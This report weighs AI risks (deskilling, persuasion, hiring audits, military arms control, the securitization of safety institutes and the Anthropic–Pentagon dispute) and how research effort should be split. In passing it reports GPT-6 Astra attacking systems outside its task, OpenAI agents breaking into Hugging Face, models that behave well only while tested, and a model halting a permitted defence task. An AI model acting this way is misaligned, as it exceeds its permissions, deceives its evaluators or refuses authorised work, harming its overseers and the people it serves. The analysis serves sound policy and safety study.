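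A study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experts lose skills after they start using AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI, but in only about 22% of those they did without it afterwards. A change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop, but if it was all due to lost skill, about six more patients in every 100 left with an undetected growth. The same loss of skill could hurt armies, whose officers may need to work without AI when an enemy jams it.

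The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. Fang and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. AI addiction is not a formal diagnosis, and nobody has good data on how common it is.

### Persuasion

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with information. But the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

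The result doesn't show that AI has changed an election. Voters have to be willing to talk to a political chatbot, and they may also hear from the other side's. Persuasion also isn't the same as disinformation, since an honest campaign could choose a more accurate model, though it might persuade fewer people. The larger danger may be the number of conversations AI can hold. A canvasser might have 50 a day, while a government that wanted to divide a rival country could pay for a million. That would make AI persuasion a national-security risk as well as a societal harm.

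### What a rule can do

Researchers can show that a hiring tool discriminates, but they can't make an employer test it or stop using it. Dependence on AI assistants raises the same difficulty. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that assistants should ask users to think for themselves and sometimes encourage them to disengage. They see no economic incentive for companies to build such assistants, so they also call for regulation.

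New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects different groups, such as men and women. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, but it gives applicants and journalists access to these ratios, which they could not otherwise get.

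The law has had little visible effect, and nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so outsiders can't tell whether the others were exempt or breaking it. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked. The city had found one possible violation, and the auditors found at least 17.

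### Does present harm come first?

A harm that is happening now isn't necessarily larger than one that may never happen. Suppose one project would spare 10,000 people a year from unfair rejection by hiring software. Another would cut the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people from 0.2% to 0.1%, which would save 10,000 lives a year on average. The second project does far more good if its estimate is right. But the first team can check its result within a year, while the second team's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing. This is a reason to trust the second estimate less, but it doesn't make the war a smaller harm.

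Some societal harms also have institutions to deal with them already. Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before employers used AI, and rejected applicants can go to court. Labour economists are tracking young workers closely, and one more AI safety researcher would probably add little to their work. An extra researcher would probably add more by studying dependence and deskilling, because AI developers have done so little about them. The researcher could, for instance, test whether an assistant that gives hints instead of answers leaves its users more capable a month later.

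Gradual disempowerment calls for different research again, because auditing hiring software would do little to stop governments from needing their citizens less. Researchers would have to track things such as how much tax revenue comes from wages, or how many official decisions still require a person's consent. So far, total employment has held up even in occupations exposed to AI, so the employment data don't show people becoming unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about much more capable AI, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it means the argument rests on reasoning rather than measured harm.

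### Shared institutions

Supporters of putting societal harms first can reply that the institutions needed to address present harms are also needed to address more dangerous AI. Tokson and colleagues argue that if a law makes the government screen models for present harms before release, officials also have a chance to spot dangerous models. Tests for toxic answers can reveal how easily people can manipulate a model and how much dangerous information it contains. Legislators can also amend an existing law to deal with a new threat instead of writing a new one.

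This reply is fairly convincing for commercial AI, because the company behind a popular chatbot may also be building the most capable models. An agency with the power to demand one set of test results could demand others. The agency would still need different experts, since someone who can compare selection rates can't necessarily judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. It would also need more staff and determination than New York has devoted to enforcing its hiring law.

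The reply is weaker for military AI. Officials who become good at inspecting civilian systems could advise a defence ministry, but they would have no right to inspect its targeting software where the law exempts military uses. Legislators would have to change those exemptions or set up a separate inspectorate inside the defence system, and better regulation of hiring tools or chatbots would not automatically lead them to do either.

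## What could safety researchers do about national-security risks?

Inspectors would lack most of the tests they need even if legislators gave them the right to examine military AI. Premise 4, that research can reduce national-security risks, depends on whether researchers can build these tests and whether governments would use them. The prospects are best for tests of a government's own systems and worst for checks on whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

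### Why AI researchers?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, argue in four steps that AI researchers must help to lead arms control:

1. Arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, because rivals found limits that benefited both sides.
2. Its diplomats and inspectors aren't prepared for military AI, which brings problems that nobody has fully understood or defined.
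3. The risks of current models, such as escalation in war games, show that arms control needs new methods and tools.
4. AI researchers must therefore take a leading role in developing them.

They accept that step 1 could be wrong. Some critics say inspections reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit, and others say treaties can't change the conflicting interests behind a war. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

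The other steps don't fully support step 4. They show that arms control needs people who understand AI, but those people could advise without leading. Safety researchers can measure how often a model recommends a military strike, but they have no special knowledge of what limits China or Russia would accept.

### Checking that states keep an agreement

Inspectors have solved hard verification problems before. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as identical from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, so inspectors could tell which type a missile was by measuring the neutrons around it, without opening it or learning how its warheads worked.

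The Soviet Union couldn't easily change that reading without changing the warheads, and trained experts from either side could check the measurement. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. A model that gives restrained advice and a model that recommends a first strike are both files of numbers, and no instrument can distinguish them. Fujimoto and Benz say that interpretability methods don't yet produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

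Inspectors could test the model instead. If it made no forbidden recommendations in 10,000 simulated crises, that would be good evidence that it makes them in fewer than about three of every 10,000 similar cases. But a model may behave well only while it is being tested, and its owner could give it new instructions an hour after the inspectors leave. An officer may be able to make a cautious model aggressive just by typing a paragraph, whereas a state has to build and fit more warheads to turn an SS-25 into an SS-20.

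A treaty on AI could limit things that inspectors can count, such as armed drones or the chips in a military data centre. Inspectors counted Soviet missiles in the same way, without ever verifying what Soviet generals would decide in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies deployed today's models.

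Chips are the more promising of the two, because they could show how much computing power a state puts into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this. Researchers could train several versions of a battlefield planner, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and compare how well they plan attacks. If the smallest were nearly as good as the largest, a limit on computing power would achieve little. That result would still be useful, since it could save negotiators years of work on the wrong limit.

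In the decades since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, its members have never agreed on a formal system of inspections, partly because private companies do much of the research, capable laboratories exist all over the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI is probably even harder to inspect. Better tools would remove one obstacle to inspections, but governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

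### Testing weapons in unfamiliar conditions

A government that wants to avoid its own accidents doesn't need a rival's consent. It does need to decide which systems to test most carefully. Badman and Rajan, with Riley Simmons-Edler and two other co-authors, propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

1. It needs machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, in order to work, and these bring risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
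2. At least one of its AI capabilities contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

Russia's Lancet drone probably meets both criteria. Reports suggest it uses AI to pick out its own targets, which would make the AI necessary for that function and give it a direct part in killing. If an operator instead steers the drone by video all the way, it meets neither. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s, finds and attacks radars on its own, but it fails the first criterion because it follows radar signals in a simple, predictable way.

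The criteria therefore exempt a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval, but cover a chatbot that only advises a general on whom to attack. This makes sense if the aim is to find systems whose behaviour engineers can't predict, but it won't satisfy people who object to any machine deciding to kill. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology can't fix that problem. The criteria are also hard to apply to a rival's weapons, since outsiders can't establish how the Lancet, for example, chooses its targets.

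For systems that meet both criteria, Badman and Rajan want international standards that specify how accurate a system must be, how far its accuracy may fall in new conditions, and which failures its owners must document. Researchers know how to design tests for these standards. They could train a target recogniser on nine landscapes, test it on a tenth, and repeat this until they had left out each landscape once. Reporting the worst result matters more than reporting the average, because the average can hide a danger to civilians in one landscape. A system that scores 98% in nine landscapes and 60% in the tenth still averages 94%.

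The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after substantial updates to a model, but doesn't define "substantial". Safety researchers could help define it by measuring how much a system's behaviour changes after updates of different sizes. British guidance from 2024 proposes certificates and outside audits, but it isn't binding.

Better tests, like better alignment, can also speed up deployment. Certifying a weapon only for the conditions in which it was tested would partly address this. A drone that passed in European farmland would then need a new test before an army used it in a desert city. But in a long war, commanders would be under pressure to ignore the limit.

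### Measuring escalation

Researchers have built tests of whether language models recommend escalation, but the results vary so much with the model and the wording that a published score is of little use for judging a particular army's software. A defence ministry could run such tests on a system before buying it and again after every update.

The tests could also include false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a false alarm instead of an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked what an AI would have done in Petrov's place.

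Researchers could test how well a given model judges warnings by giving it hundreds of simulated ones, some modelled on known false alarms. They would have to count both the real threats it dismissed and the false alarms it believed, because a model that dismissed every warning would get all the false alarms right.

Fujimoto and Benz also want researchers to detect whether people are slowly losing control of military decisions. An army could test for this by planting known errors in exercises every year. If officers caught 60% of the errors in the first year and 30% in the third, they would be trusting their software too much, provided the errors were equally hard to spot. Counting how often officers overrule the software isn't enough, because the count could also fall if the software improved.

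These measurements could reduce risk fairly soon, because they require no treaty and researchers can develop them on commercial models. But a government could also use them to choose the model that makes the most frightening threats.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals that can't agree on limits can still take confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures could start now, though they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology.

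Accidents are a good reason for safety researchers to start working on national-security risks, because a rival may not believe that an AI weapon malfunctioned. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want rivals to agree, before they deploy autonomous weapons, on how they will communicate about such failures.

Researchers could design the evidence that governments would exchange. For example, a robot that patrols a border could send a sealed record of its sensor readings and decisions to a neutral country every minute, with a code that reveals any later change. After a shooting, both governments could open the record. This would make it harder to invent a story afterwards, but it wouldn't prove that the shooting was an accident, because the robot's owner could have planned it in advance.

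Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each country may want its enemies to keep people in charge of their weapons. Even a country that distrusts the enemy's officers may fear a machine without compassion more. But competition works against this. Scharre says that armies may not want to remove people from decisions, but may feel they have to if a rival's machines make faster decisions, even bad ones.

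None of this can work unless governments talk to each other. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all". That has since begun to change. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Researchers could help the two governments decide what counts as an incident and what information to send each other.

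### Talks on autonomous weapons

The main official talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts finished a list of elements for a possible agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the final version leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. AI researchers could help measure all four, so a treaty based on this text would create less demand for their work.

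In November, the convention's 128 members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. NPR reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

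The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On 21 November the members compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

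Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, so armies must still distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. There is not yet a set of rules written specifically for these weapons.

Wider support alone wouldn't solve the problem. In a UN General Assembly committee a month before the Geneva meeting, 163 states backed negotiations. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty.

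Better verification could persuade a government that rejects binding limits because it expects its rivals to cheat, but not one that simply wants the weapons. Badman and Rajan suggest a voluntary group of states that would write testing standards and keep updating them. This has a better chance than binding limits because no single state could veto it, although states that wanted no standards could stay out. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for testing and handling accidents than for binding limits.

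### Civilian researchers and defence laboratories

Civilian researchers usually can't see classified data or examine deployed weapons, and even defence laboratories can't examine a rival's systems. Under Badman and Rajan's plan, countries would write testing standards with AI researchers, and each government's staff would apply them, so no army would have to reveal how its weapons work. This would help an army avoid accidents but do less to reassure a rival, who would have to trust the army's account of the results.

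| Task | Civilian researchers | Defence laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Publish methods and invite experts from rival states to defeat them | Check that an inspection wouldn't reveal secrets |
| Weapons testing | Design tests with public data | Run them on real weapons and classified sensor recordings |
| Escalation | Compare commercial models and publish their faults | Test the complete system with the officers who will use it |
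| Confidence-building | Meet experts from rival countries unofficially | Provide incident records for official channels |

Civilian researchers are most needed for work on verification, because both sides have to trust the method. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust an inspection tool that an American weapons laboratory had developed in secret. Civilians can also publish embarrassing results about a supplier's model that a laboratory dependent on the supplier might prefer to keep quiet.

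Final weapons tests are better left to defence laboratories, which have the hardware and test ranges. But Badman and Rajan say that armies around the world worry that they lack AI expertise, so a defence laboratory may need to hire civilian specialists before it can test anything well.

### Does military involvement help?

People on online forums about AI risk disagree about whether it would be good for the American military to take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. Supporters say that governments will need security agencies to protect advanced models from theft and to enforce rules. They also think the military might develop advanced AI itself, in which case its leaders should understand how they could lose control of it. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, also has a large budget and a long record of funding research.

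Opponents doubt that a few researchers can steer such a large organisation, and worry that officials would pick up a distorted version of their ideas. Another objection, based on Thomas Schelling's work on threats, is that if rivals learn that American defence officials badly want to prevent something, they can demand concessions by threatening to cause it. One participant feared an AI aligned with a government as much as one aligned with nobody.

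One reply is that the military has more than 1,000 partly independent headquarters, and researchers would only have to persuade one of the ten or so with enough authority and money. Those numbers are guesses, and if a few outsiders can win over a headquarters in six months, someone with worse ideas could too.

People inside AI companies have doubts too. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an OpenAI researcher discusses the company's defence deal in a personal capacity and says they would prefer AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying. The researcher also calls harm to democracy one of AI's most important risks. A military that understood AI better wouldn't necessarily reduce that risk.

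The case for military involvement is strongest when researchers can't do the work without it, such as when they need to test a deployed weapon. Pentagon money could harm verification research if it came with a demand for secrecy, because rivals won't accept inspections by a method they aren't allowed to examine.

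## What happens to safety research when governments treat it as national security?

When officials decide that AI safety research exists to protect the state, researchers may publish less and drop some subjects. So far, this approach has made the American government's own testers much less open and brought them little money. Their British counterparts have a similar security label but a bigger budget and more freedom to publish.

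### Securitization

Political scientists call this process securitization. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how officials present an issue as a threat to survival and, if their audience accepts this, can take measures that would normally not be allowed. The process works the same way whether or not the threat is real.

Suppose a public laboratory studies influenza, and the government decides that the virus could be a weapon. The laboratory's budget triples, ministers return its calls, and intelligence officers tell it what a hostile state is working on. But its Chinese colleagues can no longer visit, and it can't publish a paper that would have helped hospitals abroad. It also gives up its work on seasonal flu, which kills more people but doesn't come from an enemy.

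AI safety researchers could expect similar gains and losses. They could get money they need and access to some of the secret evidence they want. But it could become harder for outsiders to check their results, and for the researchers to study harms caused by governments.

### The British and American institutes

When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's aims by cutting back on societal harms rather than alignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, whose partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. It still publishes test results, such as those on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested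 cyberattacks in September 2026.

The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national-security risks, assess foreign models, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. It remained a civilian body that published its findings.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre test new models before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new order on testing models. The centre kept testing models internally,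 according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources. A White House memo on national security from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

The centre still wasn't publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had no permanent director, and two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Security agencies may also have received money for secret tests without outsiders knowing. But the civilian centre has so far kept its work secret without getting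 more money.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a one-page White House accord on safety. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, outside audits and board oversight. The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems they shouldn't.

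The accord gives safety teams some support inside their companies, but it is voluntary and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, so the public can't tell whether a company has kept its promises. The areas the law firm lists are all about security or control. A company could keep its promises in every one of them even if its model discriminates or makes its users dependent.

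In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is one of its vice-chairs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

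The Force's remit is wider than its leadership suggests. Another vice-chair runs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force has 120 days to report on subjects including civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. Its charter reportedly also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would help safety research, provided that researchers outside government could see at least some of the reports.

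### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Treating AI as an arms race can also make a country's own weapons less safe. In the AI Now Institute paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used the race with China and fears of extinction to replace strict military standards with weaker ones.

The standards go back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. He wanted engineers to estimate how likely a technology is to harm people, and society to decide, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to accept. The resulting limit is a risk threshold, above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million. In a city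 of a million, that is 100 deaths a year at the limit and about one a century at the target.

Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union and thought Truman had been right to use the bomb. Khlaaf and West therefore see no reason competition with China should excuse anyone from setting thresholds.

Starr also noticed that societies count harm differently. If only the total matters, one person disabled for a year is as bad as 365 people each disabled for a day. Most people would say the first is worse, because each additional day harms the same person more than the last. Starr thought autocracies and armies lean towards counting totals, while democracies combine both views. Khlaaf and West worry that arms-race thinking pushes the United States towards counting only totals, as autocracies tend to, because it uses the nation's technological lead to justify harm to soldiers and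 civilians.

Engineers turn a threshold into a requirement for a particular machine. One common scale has four safety integrity levels. A protective system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at level 1, but only 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4.

A hypothetical safeguard stops targeting software from striking hospitals. Without it, an army expects to hit 20 hospitals in a war. Parliament decides to accept no more than one such strike in 100 wars of that size. The safeguard must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most 0.05% of the time, which puts it at level 3. Its developer then has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the safeguard meets this requirement in the conditions where the army will use it.

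### What replaced those standards

Khlaaf and West call the change "safety revisionism". AI developers kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but gave the words new meanings.

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI development, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping the harm from a system in a specific use below an accepted limit | Giving a model the right goals, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
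| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a limit set beforehand | A way to set the target itself, or a claim that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without a number |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it | Prompting a model to produce harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards |
| Evaluation | Tests against the requirements of one use, ending with trials in the field | General benchmarks, such as puzzles |

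They argue that the new meanings weaken defence. An officer who has to approve a system may see the words "safety case" and assume someone has tested the system as thoroughly as an aircraft. Military models that share data and software with commercial ones also give an enemy more ways to attack, because anyone can plant false material on the public internet for a model to learn from.

Errors can also build up when one AI system feeds another. Khlaaf and West describe how Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, which these models handle poorly, and then used the results to help choose targets. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 90% of the time, independently, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed children without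 phones.

The Pentagon had a chance to set stricter rules when it created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence, but the group ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations.

Khlaaf and West want lawmakers, courts and civil society to agree on thresholds for AI, and they accept that this could take years or decades. Until then, they want armies to keep their existing standards.

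### What the older methods miss

Safety engineers start from a specific use and list the ways it could go wrong, so they may miss a danger that has nothing to do with that use. People who test AI models have to ask whether a model could teach someone to make a virus or attack other systems unprompted, questions that don't arise when certifying an airliner. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its task, and it discovered this only because its testers watched for actions that nobody had requested.

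Khlaaf and West also describe as speculative the worry that models could undermine their developers' safeguards. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It would have been hard to set a threshold for that kind of failure in advance, because nobody had any record of how often it happened.

A capability evaluation can't replace a safety case. A model that refuses to help with a virus might still mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. Capability evaluations are useful for deciding whether to release a model at all, and safety cases for deciding whether to put it in a weapon. Khlaaf and West themselves say that capability evaluations can be constructive if carried out systematically. Their strongest point is that passing one shouldn't count as approval to use a model in a weapon.

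Their account of motives is less convincing. Some companies do invoke China and extinction while selling to the Pentagon. But many researchers who fear extinction want to slow AI down, and they have little to gain from putting it into weapons quickly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic's safety restrictions as a national-security risk. Anthropic had loosened its terms for security agencies using its Claude models, but it still prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, says that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept this and that it refused the day before the deadline.

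Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and its business with other military suppliers.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon holds that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how. This is a reasonable concern. A ship might rely on a model to coordinate its defence against 200 incoming drones. If the model classified the task as autonomous killing and stopped, the crew could die because of a rule that no elected official had approved.

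Anthropic considers both prohibited uses unsafe. The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

The sides describe the restrictions differently. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Accounts of the court cases mention only the two prohibitions. Michael may have meant the company's general terms, or he may read the prohibitions more broadly than Anthropic does.

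### Two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to bring two cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply-risk designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models inside national-security systems. She also noted that days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, as if that technology were essential to the country.

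In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It upheld the designation because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work that the Pentagon considers authorised. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could offer updates.

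The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

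The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other developers, since most of them train their models to refuse some requests. A government that wants the refused task can now treat a dependable refusal as a flaw in its supply chain, even though a safety researcher sees it as a success. Developers who want military contracts therefore have a reason to prefer alignment methods that make models obey the customer rather than methods that hold models to fixed limits.

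Starr's division of labour partly supports the Pentagon, because he didn't want technologists to decide which risks a country accepts. But he wanted the public to decide through democratic institutions, and a deadline from one cabinet member involves little public debate. Congress could settle the argument by passing rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### Publication

The dispute gives companies a reason to say less about the dangers of their own products. According to Mondaq, an internal Pentagon memo raised Anthropic's risk level because of how the company had dealt with the press. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI when it urged the appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Nobody has shown that a company has withheld research for this reason,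 but a lawyer at a rival company could sensibly advise it not to publish a paper on how its model deceives people.

Government secrecy is easier to document. The administration has halted the testing centre's reports. It has also declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests are any good. The science is immature, so testers who work in secret will probably repeat one another's mistakes. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

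Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained how to get a virus design out of a model would help terrorists. But testers can publish how often a model produced something dangerous without publishing the prompts that made it do so.

### Foreign collaboration

There is less direct evidence about foreign collaboration. The Alignment Project has a Canadian partner, which shows that a security institute can work with allies. Collaboration with rivals is harder to protect. If trustworthy AI gives an army a decisive edge, as CNAS expects, a defence ministry has a motive to keep alignment methods secret. Yet Americans would be safer if Chinese laboratories had those methods too, because a misaligned model can do damage outside the country that built it.

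An official who thinks only about military advantage would classify a method that makes models report their own mistakes, while one who thinks about accidents would share it with the Chinese government. Whether to share a method also depends on what it does, since a technique that makes a model follow targeting orders more exactly would help China's army as well.

### Harms by the state itself

Research on how governments use AI is most at risk. In November the US Justice Department set up a task force on AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's list of threats, which covers foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud, but not misuse by American officials.

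To study how often face-recognition errors lead immigration officers to detain the wrong person, a researcher needs the immigration agency's records. If the agency classifies those records, she can't do the study, and if a security department funds her work, she may never propose it. Research on whether officials could use AI to seize power faces the same problem, because the people best placed to misuse a system also control access to it.

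American policy still addresses civil liberties: the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on them. But the Force answers to the president, and a report by his own officials can't replace research that those officials have no power to stop. Such research needs funding from outside the security agencies, and courts or legislators willing to order the release of records.

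## How should research effort be divided?

A funder who pays for independent research on how governments use AI has less left for arms control or alignment. To choose well, the funder has to compare what the next grant would achieve in each area. Nobody has good numbers for this, but a made-up example can show that an area can deserve the next grant without deserving most of the money.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

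80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, splits the good that one more worker does into three factors:

- Importance: how much good it would do to solve a given fraction of the problem.
- Tractability: what fraction of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more worker increases the effort.

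Multiplying the three gives how much good each extra worker does. Suppose a problem will kill a million people, and each 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of it. If 100 people work on it, one more increases effort by 1% and saves 1,000 lives. If 1,000 people work on it, one more increases effort by only 0.1% and saves 100.

This example assumes that the same percentage increase in research effort always solves the same amount, a pattern called logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why research might work this way. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take 100 months, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve the first ten in 10 months, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000. Each batch does the same amount of good but takes ten times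 as much work as the one before. Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals fit this pattern, since new drugs have arrived at a steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially.

### The best split

Let *w* be an area's weight (its importance times its tractability), and let *R* be the effort it already gets. With logarithmic returns, the area's total value is *w* ln *R* plus a constant, and its marginal value (the good done by the next unit of effort) is *w*/*R*.

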